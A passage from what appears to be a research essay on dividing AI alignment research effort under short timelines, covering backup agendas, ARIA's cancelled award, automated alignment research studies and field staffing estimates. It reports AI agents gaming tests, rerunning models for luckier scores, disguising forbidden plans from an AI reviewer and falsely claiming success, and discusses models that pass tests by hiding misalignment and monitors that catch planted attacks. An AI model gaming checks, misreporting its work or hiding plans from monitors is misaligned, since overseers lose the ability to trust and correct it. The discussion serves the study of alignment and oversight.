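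A short timeline is a good reason to shrink a backup agenda but a much weaker reason to close it, because few planners can be sure of the deadline. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the deadline comes too soon for B. The reserve then adds 0.04 on average, far more than the 0.006 it takes from A. With these numbers, the planner would need to be about 94% sure of the early deadline to justify giving up the reserve.

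Focusing on option value can also distract people from more basic questions. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that accounting for it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Similarly, keeping a reserve won't make up for badly overestimating both agendas.

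### When the favourite fails without showing it

The calculation depends heavily on the 0.4 chance of seeing A fail. If a misaligned model detects that it is being tested and behaves well during the tests, the planner won't see that A has failed and won't know to switch.

Even a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone can pass tests it should fail. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI* that testers can try only a limited set of questions, while users will try others and build the model into larger systems that nobody tested.

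Suppose A's training method has a 40% chance of working, and a model trained by a working method always passes. If a badly trained model also passes half the time, a pass raises the planner's confidence in A from 40% to 57%. If it passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to 43%. In the second case, the planner would learn almost nothing from two years of good results, although they would feel like steady confirmation.

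This lowers the value of the reserve. If A's failures show up half as often, so that the 0.4 becomes 0.2, the total falls from 0.474 to 0.424. If they never show up, it falls to 0.374, which is slightly worse than having no reserve.

Work done in parallel beforehand can hold its value better because it doesn't depend on a warning. If developers use both methods on the same system, the 7–5 division still gives 0.474 even when A's failures are invisible. For example, an already installed monitor could block a dangerous action by a model that everyone believed was safe.

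But this is true only of agendas that work as layers. If A and B are rivals, developers who see nothing wrong with A will use A, and a finished B will go unused. The 7–5 division then gives 0.330, less than the 0.380 from putting every team on A. Undetected failure therefore supports parallel work on methods that developers can combine, but counts against work on a rival that they would adopt only after a warning.

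This is also a reason to improve the tests. In the reserve example, a team that raised the chance of seeing A fail from 0.20 to 0.24 would add 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, nearly twice what the twelfth team adds by working on A. Researchers can judge the tests by deliberately training models with hidden flaws and counting how many the testers find. A good score would be reassuring about flaws of that kind, but a superintelligent system might hide its aims in ways nobody thought to test.

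### What to write down before concentrating

A planner who intends to switch if things go badly should decide in advance what would count as going badly. A funding call from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a useful model. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In June 2025, the call offered £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation that would develop the machine-learning part.

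In the call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the agency asked applicants to:

- list the ideas they would test, and why each was promising, on the understanding that they would drop most of them;
- propose a measure of progress for each of four technical objectives, with a baseline from tools that anyone could already use;
- predict how each measure would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI;
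- describe the obstacles that could prevent success.

ARIA also planned quarterly reports and set July 2026 as the date for cutting the programme's application areas to between two and four. The baseline is especially valuable, because a comparison with simple tools exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. The prediction about general AI progress is unusual and just as useful, because if a measure improves only as fast as it would have anyway, the agenda has contributed nothing to the improvement.

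ARIA didn't ask applicants to name a result that would end the whole award. A planner should add one. For a monitoring agenda, it might read: "By June 2027, our monitor will catch 80% of planted attacks on a model it has never seen. The simplest alternative catches 60%. If we aren't at least 10 points ahead of that alternative by then, half the teams will move to B." (The figures are invented.) Someone can check whether this condition has been met, unlike a promise to "review progress".

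The rule in that example cuts the agenda back unless a good result appears. This suits alignment better than the more natural rule of continuing unless something goes wrong, because problems in alignment may stay hidden. A deceptive model might still produce a good result, but the rule prevents teams from staying on an agenda merely because nobody has looked very hard for its faults.

### How ARIA stopped part of its programme

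ARIA had divided the money into stages. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the first stage of the machine-learning work paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals, and the £18 million award would follow. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to review them that month and choose a winner in November.

ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, the programme's director, explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the award would have paid for now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. He told two colleagues he would probably select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that they could depart from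 the process so close to the deadline.

The rest of the programme changed over the following months:

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Build a language and software for checking safety proofs | Kept existing contracts, widened the aims and added the £18m |
| Machine learning | £18m to one organisation, 2026–27 | Cancelled before the award |
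| Applications | Small first projects, then large awards in areas such as power grids | Let the first projects finish, dropped the planned second call and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

ARIA shifted to applications partly because an assumption had failed. It had thought that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it now considers that hypothesis falsified. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised thesis of May 2026 that another reason was that timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind mathematically verified safeguards had become less likely.

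Splitting the machine-learning award into two stages clearly helped. ARIA had committed only the small first part when its view changed, so it could move £18 million without breaking a contract. The applicants probably bore much of the remaining burden, since ARIA had asked them for 30 to 50 pages and evidence of at least £3.6 million in outside funding.

The reviews did less. The decision to cancel came out of a conversation, before the date on which ARIA had planned to judge the proposals. Nobody had started the research, so it had not failed. Conditions outside the programme had changed, and stopping criteria that covered only the research results would have missed this. A planner should therefore also write down the outside assumptions that an agenda relies on, such as how capable freely available AI will be, and check them on the same dates as the research results.

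Judging whether ARIA decided well is harder. Reading the proposals would have taken a few weeks and might have turned up something surprising. But if a dedicated team really was no longer needed, even an excellent proposal wouldn't have changed that. All of this comes from ARIA's own account, and there is no outcome yet to judge the decision by because the programme runs until the end of 2027.

ARIA has since shortened its cycles. It now considers cybersecurity proposals in quarterly batches and may decide to fund none in a given round. The teams it funds will work in eight-week sprints, while a separate partner attacks what they build. This gives ARIA many more chances to change course before the end of 2027, and the outside attacker makes hidden faults somewhat easier to find. Ammann also lists questions the programme will keep revisiting, including how well alignment methods hold up as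 AI advances, but she doesn't name any result that would settle them.

### What a reserve has to contain

A line of work is easy to close but hard to restart. Dixit and Pindyck describe American farmers and copper producers in the mid-1980s who kept operating at a loss after prices collapsed. If they had closed, their workers would have scattered to other industries and places, and reassembling those skills after a recovery would have been expensive. They accepted the losses to keep the option of making money later.

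An alignment reserve also consists mainly of people. It needs at least one person who could lead the agenda if ten more teams suddenly joined it. That person should be researching B's hardest open problem, because someone paid only to stand by is likely to leave or fall behind.

The reserve also needs code that runs on current models. Software written for the models of two years ago might take months to repair, leaving less time for research after a switch. The team can easily check for this problem by rerunning B's main experiment on each new generation of models. If that takes more than a few weeks, B's lead time is longer than the planner thinks, and the reserve will expire sooner.

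The third part is a set of written problem statements that explain what B is trying to show, what people have tried, why it didn't work, and which tasks a newcomer could start on. Dalrymple's original thesis included a draft list of theoretical problems for this kind of purpose, and he expected researchers to change course on them as often as every month. Without such a list, the people already working on B spend the first months after a switch explaining it to newcomers.

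Unspent money is also useful, and it is easier to hold in reserve than people are. In May 2026, ARIA still had unallocated applications money. But a planner with money and no researchers needs longer to switch agendas than one with both, so with two years left it may already be too late to use a reserve made up only of money.

### How reviews go wrong

The farmers who stayed open were keeping an option, but they would have looked much like people who couldn't bear to admit a loss. Research leaders who want to continue a failing agenda can easily justify it as preserving option value. A planner can ask them what event would make the agenda worth expanding again, and by what date. If they can't answer, they probably want to continue because of what they have already spent.

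Careers make switching harder. Someone who has worked on A for five years has the most relevant knowledge but also the most to lose, so they should give evidence at the review and leave the decision to someone else. ARIA's experience is only weakly reassuring. Dalrymple cancelled part of a programme he had designed himself, which is to his credit, but the organisation that would have done the work didn't exist yet, so it had no staff to disappoint. ARIA let teams that already had contracts finish. That may well have been right, but it fits the suspicion that stopping is much easier before anyone has been hired.

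People can also soften the criteria after seeing the results. For example, a monitor that was supposed to catch 80% of attacks might catch 71%, and the team might explain that the new model was unusually difficult or ask for six more months. The explanation is sometimes true, but each extension uses up time that B would need. In the table of review dates, delaying the 12-month review by six months cuts the reserve's value from 0.10 to 0.07, and delaying it by a year cuts it to zero. The planner can allow changes to the criteria until the results are known.

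Strict criteria have a cost as well, because a review can condemn an agenda that would have worked. Suppose this happens in 5% of the cases where A would succeed. Switching to B then loses

0.374 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.014,

which is more than twice what the reserve team took from A in the first place. The reserve is still well worth having at these odds. But a planner who can't be sure that A has failed would do better to move most of the teams and leave one behind, so that A becomes the reserve.

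## If AI systems do the later research

Suppose twelve teams have a two-year deadline. If people do all the research, there are 288 team-months of work to divide. But if, after 18 months, AI systems start doing as much research as another 120 teams, nearly 80% of the research happens in the last six months. Labour is then no longer scarce at the end, even though the deadline is the same.

Abundant labour makes concentrating less attractive. In the 12-team example, agenda A can never have more than a 0.4 chance of working and agenda B never more than 0.3, however many teams join. With 132 teams, both can get almost all the way there, and the chance that at least one works is

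1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58,

compared with 0.40 for A alone. Trials also become cheaper, so a planner who expects this boom might leave much of the exploring until it arrives.

Extra labour doesn't speed up everything, though. A three-month training run still takes three months. If alignment research must be finished before the first automated researcher is trained, that researcher can't help with it. Anyone counting on AI labour is therefore planning for the later deadline, the arrival of a system that could overpower humanity.

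### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on AI's role in its research. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and none at AL5.

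That figure measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the work goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR's estimate of a doubled pace was for October. Staff surveys are a poor way to settle the question because it is hard to get calibrated answers from them, according to earlier research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

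As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, OpenAI advertised in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this anecdote.

The work that people must still do limits how much AI can speed up research. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If people must do a fifth of a project at their usual speed, no amount of AI labour can finish it more than five times as fast. In alignment, the work left to people probably includes judging what a result means.

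### An unfinished agenda as instructions

In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* defended work that people alone could not make practical for decades. Nesov expects AI systems to take over alignment research at some point, and he thinks people will be able to direct them much better along a line of research that somebody already understands. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could serve as a prompt, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. He therefore argues that researchers should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months that remain. He mainly had agent foundations and decision theory in mind, since interpretability and AI control more plausibly have short-term uses.

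This is an objection to premise 1 of the argument for concentrating, because the benefits no longer have to wait for people to use what they learned. The objection holds even if long timelines are very unlikely.

It does require several other things to go right. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that trustworthy AI researchers arrive before the deadline, and a 0.6 chance that somebody then gives them the compute to pursue this agenda. Suppose also that one team's work today raises their chance of success from 0.10 to 0.15. The groundwork then adds

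0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015

to the agenda's chance of success. If the agenda succeeds or fails independently of A, this is worth about 0.009 to the planner, because the agenda matters only where A fails. That beats the 0.006 that a twelfth team adds to A, but it is far less than the 0.042 from a first team on B. With these numbers, a planner should staff a usable second agenda before laying groundwork for AI systems, but should do both before putting the last team on the favourite.

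Commenters who disagreed with Nesov mostly disputed one or another of these quantities. There is now some evidence on the last one, which is whether AI systems can advance an agenda and whether human groundwork helps.

### Research that a program can score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's beliefs instead of telling the truth). Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from three to five benchmarks. It then tried again. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top-ranked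 method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

Anthropic, which supported the work, doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods differed only by luck, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true level. The humans submitted roughly four ideas per failure, and the best of four would score about 1.0 standard deviation too high.

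Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

The side effects were also larger than the summary implies. Anthropic says the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, but the full report shows the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check that Chen and colleagues used can miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

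One part of the study bears on Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Every run began with the same survey of published research, so the result shows only that one more idea adds little to a large literature, not that human groundwork is unhelpful. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. With one run per condition, this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that AI researchers benefit from what people have already worked out. An obscure theoretical agenda has much less literature behind it, so each piece of groundwork might matter more there.

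The agents also improved a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Opus 4.8. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it. However, the agents were optimising for the same automated audit that produced these figures, so the result may overstate how much safer the model became.

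Similar projects have also relied on measurable tasks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. According to Winsome Marketing's company blog, Anthropic acknowledged that its findings didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

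### Research that only experts can judge

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended questions. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was built for. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to write a publishable paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

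They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents were bad at deciding which hypotheses deserved more work. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, gave up on them after small, weak tests, and ended with something less interesting. AI reviewers repeatedly told them the drafts weren't good enough, and they responded mostly by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

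In bandit terms, the agents stopped exploring much too early. PrimeScientist avoided this by tying its choices to the remaining budget, but it also had a program that scored every attempt.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the submissions. But their criticisms were specific. One grader pointed out that an agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced much the same failures.

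The study doesn't test Nesov's idea, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents no hints about promising approaches. Bowkis and colleagues propose a closer test, which would give agents the meeting notes, intermediate documents and code from a completed research project and measure how well they continue the work, compared with people. If agents do much better with these materials than with the research question alone, unfinished agendas are worth writing down.

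### Why cheap attempts favour scorable agendas

Chen and colleagues put the price of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours use at most $960 of model time. Spread over 150 attempts, that is about $6 each, not counting the hardware for training. The cost is this low only because a program scores the attempts, and cheap attempts don't help an agenda much if judging them is still slow and expensive. If an expert had to spend a day judging each attempt, at the $150 an hour that the human researchers received, judging all 150 would cost $180,000 and take 150 working days.

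Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and they worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is dividing resources among research directions, so it would be risky to leave the choice of agendas to AI. They also note that capabilities research usually has clearer measures than alignment research. AI labour may therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment.

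Within alignment, AI labour will probably go to training methods, monitors and other work that can be benchmarked. A funder who compares agendas by results per dollar will then see conceptual work fall further behind, even if it is as promising as before. The funder might stop funding it for the poor reason that its results are hard to score.

By contrast, if AI systems will soon do work that a program can score for a few dollars an attempt, human researchers should probably do less of that work now and spend more time on questions that AI handles badly. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly suggested delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap. People could also turn vague questions into ones that a program can score, but this is valuable only if the score tracks what matters. Researchers on sparse autoencoders, for example, made steady progress on a measure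 that turned out to be a poor indicator of usefulness.

Some scores are also slow to obtain. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent that can test hundreds of ideas in 48 hours on a small model might manage only a handful under those conditions.

### What the groundwork displaces

One of Nesov's critics accepts that a half-finished theory is better than none, but guesses that short timelines still make long-horizon research only a tenth as useful. Deep theory takes time away from monitoring, interpretability or policy work that could help with systems about to arrive.

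The critic gives no calculation for the factor of ten, and the factor alone wouldn't settle whether theory should wait. If a theory would have been fifty times as valuable as a twelfth team on the leading agenda, it is still five times as valuable after the discount. If it would have been only five times as valuable, it is now half as valuable and should wait. The objection therefore weakens as usable agendas go from short of people to crowded. It also depends on the person, because a decision theorist who would need a year to become useful at monitoring gives up little by staying with theory.

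The same critic suspects that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Who would give the agenda compute

Another commenter thought that AI systems would pursue an agenda only if an AI company's leaders respected it or the systems could persuade them. On that view, theorists should work on their credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their research would help. Someone replied that company leaders hardly matter, because the best models reach the public quickly and outsiders can use them as long as one company keeps selling access.

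At present this seems right for small projects. Opus 4.8 was on sale, a small nonprofit could have afforded its use in both experiments, and Anthropic has released the software that ran its agents. But others in the discussion expected companies to keep more compute for their own research as that research became more productive, or to restrict their best models to prevent misuse. One noted that if progress sped up, a 90-day lag might mean a huge difference in ability. Anthropic's three unreleased models show that outsiders already work with somewhat older systems.

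Inside a company, an agenda may need little support from leadership to get a lot of labour. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the part used for research that AI itself carried out. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If agents were divided roughly as that computing power was, about 3,600 of them were doing safety research. One per cent of those would be 36 agents working around the clock on an agenda that may have had three people.

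### How much compute safety should get, and when

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company divides its computing power, starting with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. In the model, getting from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months, and at full speed there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way. A regulator may move computing power from the other two uses to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have had over those 18 months.

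If the extra safety compute comes only from customers' share and the shares stay constant, safety's share can rise from 5% to about 15%. The regulator does better by spending more of the safety compute early. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who thinks the initial risk is lower. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

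Early spending does better because safety knowledge reduces all later danger. Gan multiplies the danger at each moment by e^(−S), where S is the stock of knowledge, and S grows by 0.086 a month at the ordinary level of safety research. About eight months of that research therefore halve the danger from then on. What researchers learn in month 2 helps for 16 months, and what they learn in month 17 helps for one. Extra compute has diminishing returns, since the rate of learning is proportional to

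0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%).

Tripling the safety share makes learning only about 37% faster.

Some of the extra compute should sometimes come from capability research rather than all of it from customers. If customers can immediately use the compute that capability research frees up when it finishes, delaying the finish deprives them of a lot, so it is better to take the extra compute from them directly. If they can't, capability research should contribute too. It should also contribute if it starts with more than about 64% of the compute, and one company's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on compute goes to something other than paying customers.

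These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The speed of learning is based on a judgement in the same example that a careful approach, which Gan interprets as a 12-month pause, could reduce the risk to 40%. The model also assumes that a regulator can observe and enforce the compute shares at a single company, that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and that the danger ends after the 18 months. If safety research is less productive than the model assumes, which seems quite possible, moving compute to it achieves less.

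The model is relevant to whether exploration should wait, but not to the choice between agendas, because it treats safety research as a single activity. Its baseline assumes that a given share of compute produces safety knowledge at a constant rate, and Gan notes that the case for early spending can fail if that rate rises fast. Anyone who expects AI systems to transform alignment in the final months is assuming such a rise. The results of Chen and colleagues make that assumption look reasonable for work that can be scored, but those of Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to explore open-ended questions now.

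### Bad guidance and untrustworthy researchers

Groundwork could also do harm. The critic who proposed the factor of ten asked how sure anyone is that agent foundations points in the right direction, and worried that passing a flawed agenda to AI systems would entrench bad ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents followed the literature closely, which gives this worry some support. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique.

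The agents did change course on two other failures when a different kind of training scored better on a benchmark. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, which had no such score, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours. A flawed theory is therefore most dangerous in the conceptual work that Nesov wants to hand over. Theorists can reduce the danger by writing down the strongest objections to their agenda and what would show that it is wrong, much as a human-held reserve needs a record of what failed.

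Other commenters doubted that anyone could trust the AI doing the research. One gave this as one of several reasons to see the argument as a way for researchers to feel better about their work. Another noted that current systems have few goals of their own, so systems that help with research might also have few.

Chen and colleagues found present-day agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents often stated their intentions in their written reasoning, which a more careful cheater wouldn't do. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

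Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents doing research could mislead people even if they are honest. Developers train the agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones human reviewers miss. The agents also produce far more research than people can read carefully. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Some alignment problems may also be impossible to solve in the time available, and nobody would have a test to expose a false claim of success.

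Understanding an agenda in advance gives people some protection, because they can check an AI's theory of agency much better if they have worked on the subject themselves. That protection isn't enough if the AI is both deceptive and far more capable than its reviewers. In the worked example, the value of every unfinished agenda is multiplied by 0.5, the chance that AI researchers are trustworthy. Work on monitoring and testing that raised this chance to 0.6 would make each of those agendas worth a fifth more. Theorists who hope that AI will complete their work therefore have a strong reason to support this near-term research, even though it competes with them for funding.

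## What researchers, laboratories and funders should each do

In the worked example, one planner assigns all 12 teams, but nobody does this for the alignment field. Researchers choose among the jobs they can get, laboratories assign their own staff, and funders choose among the proposals they receive. The right division of effort for the whole field is also not the right one for each person in it, because most researchers can work seriously on only one agenda at a time.

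### Where the next team should go

Suppose eight teams already work on agenda A, none works on B, and four more teams are about to choose between them. If the four join A, the chance of success rises from 0.346 to 0.380. If they start B instead, it rises to 0.470, provided that the agendas fail independently. Working on B would then add more than three times as much to the chance of success, even if the four teams are right that A is more promising. Much of A's promise comes from the eight teams already working on it, and they will continue whatever the newcomers do.

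The 12 teams don't need a planner to divide themselves reasonably well between A and B. If they choose one at a time, and each goes where it adds most, the first two pick A, the third picks B, and they end up in the best division, with seven on A and five on B. If each team tosses a coin instead, they do almost as well, with an average of 0.461 compared with 0.474 for the best division. They do badly only if they all follow the same reasoning at the same time. The result is 0.380 if they all choose A because they think it is better, and 0.285 if they all choose B because they expect A to be overcrowded.

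New teams should sometimes join the agenda that already has more teams. If A needs ten teams to achieve anything, as in the earlier threshold example, two of the four newcomers should go to A and two to B, which gives 0.471. Sending all four to B would waste the work of the eight teams already on A and give only 0.190. Joining A can also be better when both agendas could fail for the same reason. If the chance of such a common cause is more than about 58%, all four newcomers do more good on A.

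Skills matter too, though less than one might expect. If the newcomers specialize in A and work at half speed on B, sending them to B still gives 0.423. A becomes the better place for them only if they would work on B at less than about a fifth of their usual speed.

### Where the people are

Applying this to real agendas requires knowing how many people work on each. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, has the most detailed public estimates. It gives the number of full-time-equivalent staff for most agendas. Each entry took about two hours to compile.

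| Agenda | What the work involves | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting models by optimising their outputs, as in feedback training | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Working out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Classifiers and monitors around a finished model | Over 100 |
| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders and related tools | 50–100 |
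| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Getting useful work from models that may be trying to subvert it | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Supervising strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI | Building predictors without goals of their own | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and what it means to align them | 3 |
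| Debate; agent foundations | Described in earlier sections | No estimate |

These figures shouldn't be added together, because the same person can appear under several agendas. The ranges are also wide. One more person might add a lot to control if it had five people, but might barely matter if it had 50. The Scientist AI estimate looks too low or out of date, since the $35 million that LawZero has raised would pay for far more than ten people. The review's *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, so a typical entry may now be about a fifth too low.

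Even so, by these estimates, iterative alignment has at least two and a half times as many people as reverse engineering and at least 50 times as many as Scientist AI. This imbalance doesn't prove that the field has chosen badly. Many of the 500 probably work on making products more useful and better behaved, and would have similar jobs even if nobody worried about superintelligence. The estimate is also qualified with the words "in some sense".

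They also list what this kind of work assumes, for instance that AI progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Those assumptions may be right, but hundreds of people already do work that depends on them, and far fewer work on the cases where they are wrong. The review classifies control and reverse engineering as work for the worst case, in which models seek power and hide it well.

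The number of papers on an agenda can lag behind researchers' opinion of it, as sparse coding shows. The review lists 44 publications on sparse coding, more than for any other agenda except attacks on current models, even though Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given such work a lower priority in 2025. Some of those papers must have been under way before the team announced this, and several criticise the method. The count is therefore weak evidence that people kept joining a disappointing agenda.

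### Where the money comes from

The review names funders for many agendas but doesn't compile the amounts. The clearest figures are for the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up in 2025. It started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

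The Alignment Project made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. It offered up to £1 million per project, and an even split of the £27 million would give each £450,000. Its scope is broad. The fund's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The first question includes monitoring and control, and the second includes most of the rest of alignment.

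Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder in this area. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, calculated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Spending has probably risen since then. The *Shallow Review* lists a call for proposals from the same year as the review that offered $40 million across 21 research areas, though some of that money may not have been spent.

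The review names Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, as a funder of more than 20 agendas. (Coefficient Giving also funded the review.) The topics are diverse, but the same organisation decides which proposals in each are good enough, and counting agendas doesn't reveal this kind of concentration. If its staff tend to undervalue work that is hard to explain in a proposal, agendas with nothing else in common could all be underfunded.

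### What the counts miss

The largest gap is unpublished work inside AI companies. The compilers used only public information, and say they mostly captured work that people can already write papers about. A company could have 30 people on an agenda that appears to have five. The companies' own documents don't provide this missing information. Google DeepMind has published an overall approach, and Anthropic has published several statements of its research directions. For OpenAI, the review found no public alignment agenda beyond one researcher's personal views, and no named successor to Superalignment, its former team for aligning superintelligent systems.

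The review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1% at the one with the smallest share. These shares exclude AI agents, an omission that matters more each month. If about 3,600 agents were doing safety research at Anthropic in August, as estimated from its compute figures, the number of human staff is a poor guide to how much safety work gets done there.

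The review can also be wrong about public work. After it appeared, AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, pointed out that its entry cited papers with invented titles, and the entry now lists real ones. The mistake didn't involve staff numbers, but it is a reason to check an entry before basing a career or a grant on it.

An agenda that looks neglected may be one that AI companies are working on without publishing. Someone thinking of starting work on it should ask a few people inside those companies. They may not be able to describe their results, but they can often say whether a project would be a waste of time.

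### A researcher choosing where to work

A researcher needs to find where their own work would add most before the deadline, rather than the best agenda in the field. The answer depends heavily on how soon they could start contributing.

Suppose the leader of a ninth team would need two months to become useful on A and nine months on B, which nobody has started. With no delay, the team would add 0.012 on A or 0.043 on B. If its contribution is proportional to its useful months, then with 24 months left it would add 0.011 on A or 0.027 on B. The two are about equal with 12 months left, and A is better with less time than that. A short timeline can therefore justify an individual joining the favourite, even if it wouldn't justify the whole field doing so. Forethought's advice that experienced people should focus on short timelines applies to those who can start immediately.

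Newcomers also need mentors, and most mentors work on popular agendas. A group of three can't easily train a fourth person. If the newcomer takes up a fifth of each member's time, the group loses 0.6 of a person's time, so even a fully productive recruit would add only 0.4. A beginner may do better to spend a year in a large interpretability group and then move. But if the deadline is 18 months away, that may leave too little time after the move, so the beginner should choose an agenda they would be content to stay with. This reasoning applies to beginners, but a small agenda may be unable to exist without one of the few people who can already lead research.

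Researchers should also consider who would do the job if they didn't. If a laboratory would otherwise hire someone 90% as good, accepting the offer adds only a tenth of what the researcher produces there. The person who missed out might do valuable work elsewhere, but might also leave the field. On an agenda that nobody else wants to join, almost all of the researcher's work would otherwise go undone. However, an agenda may have no applicants because it is a bad idea, or it may have no money to pay them.

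Researchers deciding whether to join an agenda can check their reasons by finishing the sentence "In my first three months I would…" with a task that nobody working on it is already doing. If they can, they probably understand what the agenda needs next, but if they can say only that it is the most important agenda, or that the best people work on it, they may be copying others. Other people's choices are some evidence that an agenda is promising, but weak evidence if those people all heard the same talk.

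### A laboratory with a model to release

Laboratories can do research that outsiders can't, such as training large models in several ways to compare them, studying a model's internal activity before release, and observing how its agents behave in real use. This work should make up much of their safety research. Even if every laboratory concentrated on it, the field could still be diverse, because universities and nonprofits could take on theory and experiments with smaller models.

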